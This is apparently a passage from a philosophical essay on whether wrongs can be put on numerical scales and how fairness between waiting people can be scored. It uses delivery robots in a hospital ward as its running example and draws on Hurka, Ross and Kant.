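Minutes of tardiness form a ratio scale, so run C is exactly fifteen times as late as run B, but it doesn't follow that it was fifteen times as wrong. If we know only that a longer delay is a worse wrong, other things equal, we have an ordinal scale, and adding or averaging its numbers is meaningless. The first section compared a fleet that made one delivery an hour late with a fleet that made ten deliveries a minute late. Counted in minutes, their totals are 60 and 10, so the first fleet is worse. If we instead score a minute's delay as 1 and an hour's as 5, the longer delay still scores worse, but the totals become 5 and 10, so the second fleet is worse.

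The same problem affects Hurka's gap view. In the table above, the duties had strengths of 10, 6 and 1, and the second act had the larger gap. Changing the 6 to a 2 leaves the duties in the same order but makes the gaps 8 and 1, so the first act is now worse. The view therefore needs at least an interval scale. Hurka accepts this and thinks our intuitions supply rough measures, since we can judge that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise.

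One way to construct an interval scale is to ask people to compare risks. If nurses consider a guaranteed 15-minute delay as bad as a 40 percent chance of an hour's delay and a 60 percent chance of none, then the badness of a 15-minute delay is 40 percent of the way from "on time" to "an hour late". This works only if the answers are consistent. For example, mixing the same third possibility into two gambles must not reverse their ranking. Even consistent answers may partly reflect how much the nurses dislike risk, so treating them as measurements of wrongness requires a further argument.

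A ratio scale also needs a zero and some way of adding wrongs together. The zero can simply stand for no wrong at all, but adding is harder. On an additive ratio scale, enough small wrongs always outweigh a large one, so some number of broken lunch appointments would have to be worse than a murder, which many people would deny. Defenders of such a scale can answer that we accept such trades indirectly, since a hospital that lets its robots move at a useful speed accepts a tiny risk of a fatal collision so that thousands of meals arrive hot. But a hospital can accept that risk without judging that the meals outweigh a death that is certain.

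Some orderings, such as an exact strict priority between continuous quantities, can't be put on a single numerical scale. Each level of the higher-ranked quantity would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of the lower-ranked one. Each stretch would contain a different fraction, but there are more levels than fractions, so this is impossible. This obstacle is mostly theoretical, because a log has finitely many entries and any complete ranking of finitely many entries can be represented by numbers.

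Incomplete rankings are a more practical problem. Suppose a ward manager can't say which is worse, an honest delay of 15 minutes or a delay of 5 minutes with a false message. If the two were equally bad, shortening the honest delay to 14 minutes would make it the lesser wrong. But the manager may still be unable to say which is worse. Then neither of the original delays is worse, and they aren't equally bad either. Numerical scores can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

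A defender can reply that one of them really is worse and the manager just doesn't know which. Ross similarly assumes that goodness has a definite amount, even though nobody can state it with confidence. Another reply is to drop the single number and try a range of weights, as the ward could with uncertain harm curves. The robot would act when every weight gives the same ranking and refer all other cases to a nurse.

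Some moral theories would rule out grading wrongs by seriousness. Hurka reports that some Stoics considered all wrongs equal. He also argues that on a straightforward reading of Kant, an act either treats a person merely as a means or doesn't, so a lying promise to have lunch would be as serious as a murder. He regards this as an objection to such views. On such a theory, delivering a painkiller a minute late would be as serious as never delivering it, which few hospitals would accept.

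### Fairness between people who wait

Total lateness also leaves out who waits. Ross's main complaint about theories that only maximise good is that they ignore who receives it, and the same complaint applies to theories that only minimise delay. Suppose a robot brings two patients a pill each day, and every day one of the two pills comes 5 minutes late, for a total of 50 minutes over ten days. If the robot always starts at the near end of the corridor, the patient at the far end bears all 50 minutes, whereas alternating ends would "split" them into 25 minutes each.

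Tracking lateness by patient can fix this. The ward could add up each patient's minutes of lateness, square each sum and total the squares, which gives 2,500 for the fixed route and 1,250 for the alternating one. It would also have to choose the period to count over. A patient who stays for one night has no later deliveries to even things out.

Suppose two patients ask for the same painkiller at the same moment, and the robot can bring only one of them on time, leaving the other to wait 15 minutes past the deadline. Tossing a coin seems fairer than always favouring the patient with the lower room number, but the resulting delays are the same. Here too, the score can reflect the difference if it uses each patient's expected lateness before the choice, which is 7.5 minutes each with the coin, and 0 and 15 minutes with the room-number rule.

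Expected lateness doesn't reveal every unfair choice. If a porter serves whoever offers a tip, and the two patients are equally likely to offer one, each has the same expected lateness as with the coin toss, 7.5 minutes. But the patient who has to wait has a complaint that the loser of a coin toss lacks, because a tip is no reason to relieve one person's pain before another's. Tips favour people with money, so a larger data set would often show unequal delays, but the complaint would be just as strong if the delays were equal.

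The complaint can arise even when nobody is late. Suppose one patient asks at minute 0 and another at minute 5, and the robot reaches the second patient at minute 10 and the first at minute 15, both within their deadlines. If the second patient was in much worse pain, the first has little reason to object. If the robot passed the second patient's door on its way, the first has a stronger objection, though the saving in travel time may justify the order. If a member of staff moved a friend up the queue, the objection is justified. The log contains the same four times in each case, so the ward can distinguish the cases only if it also records why the robot served the patients out of order.
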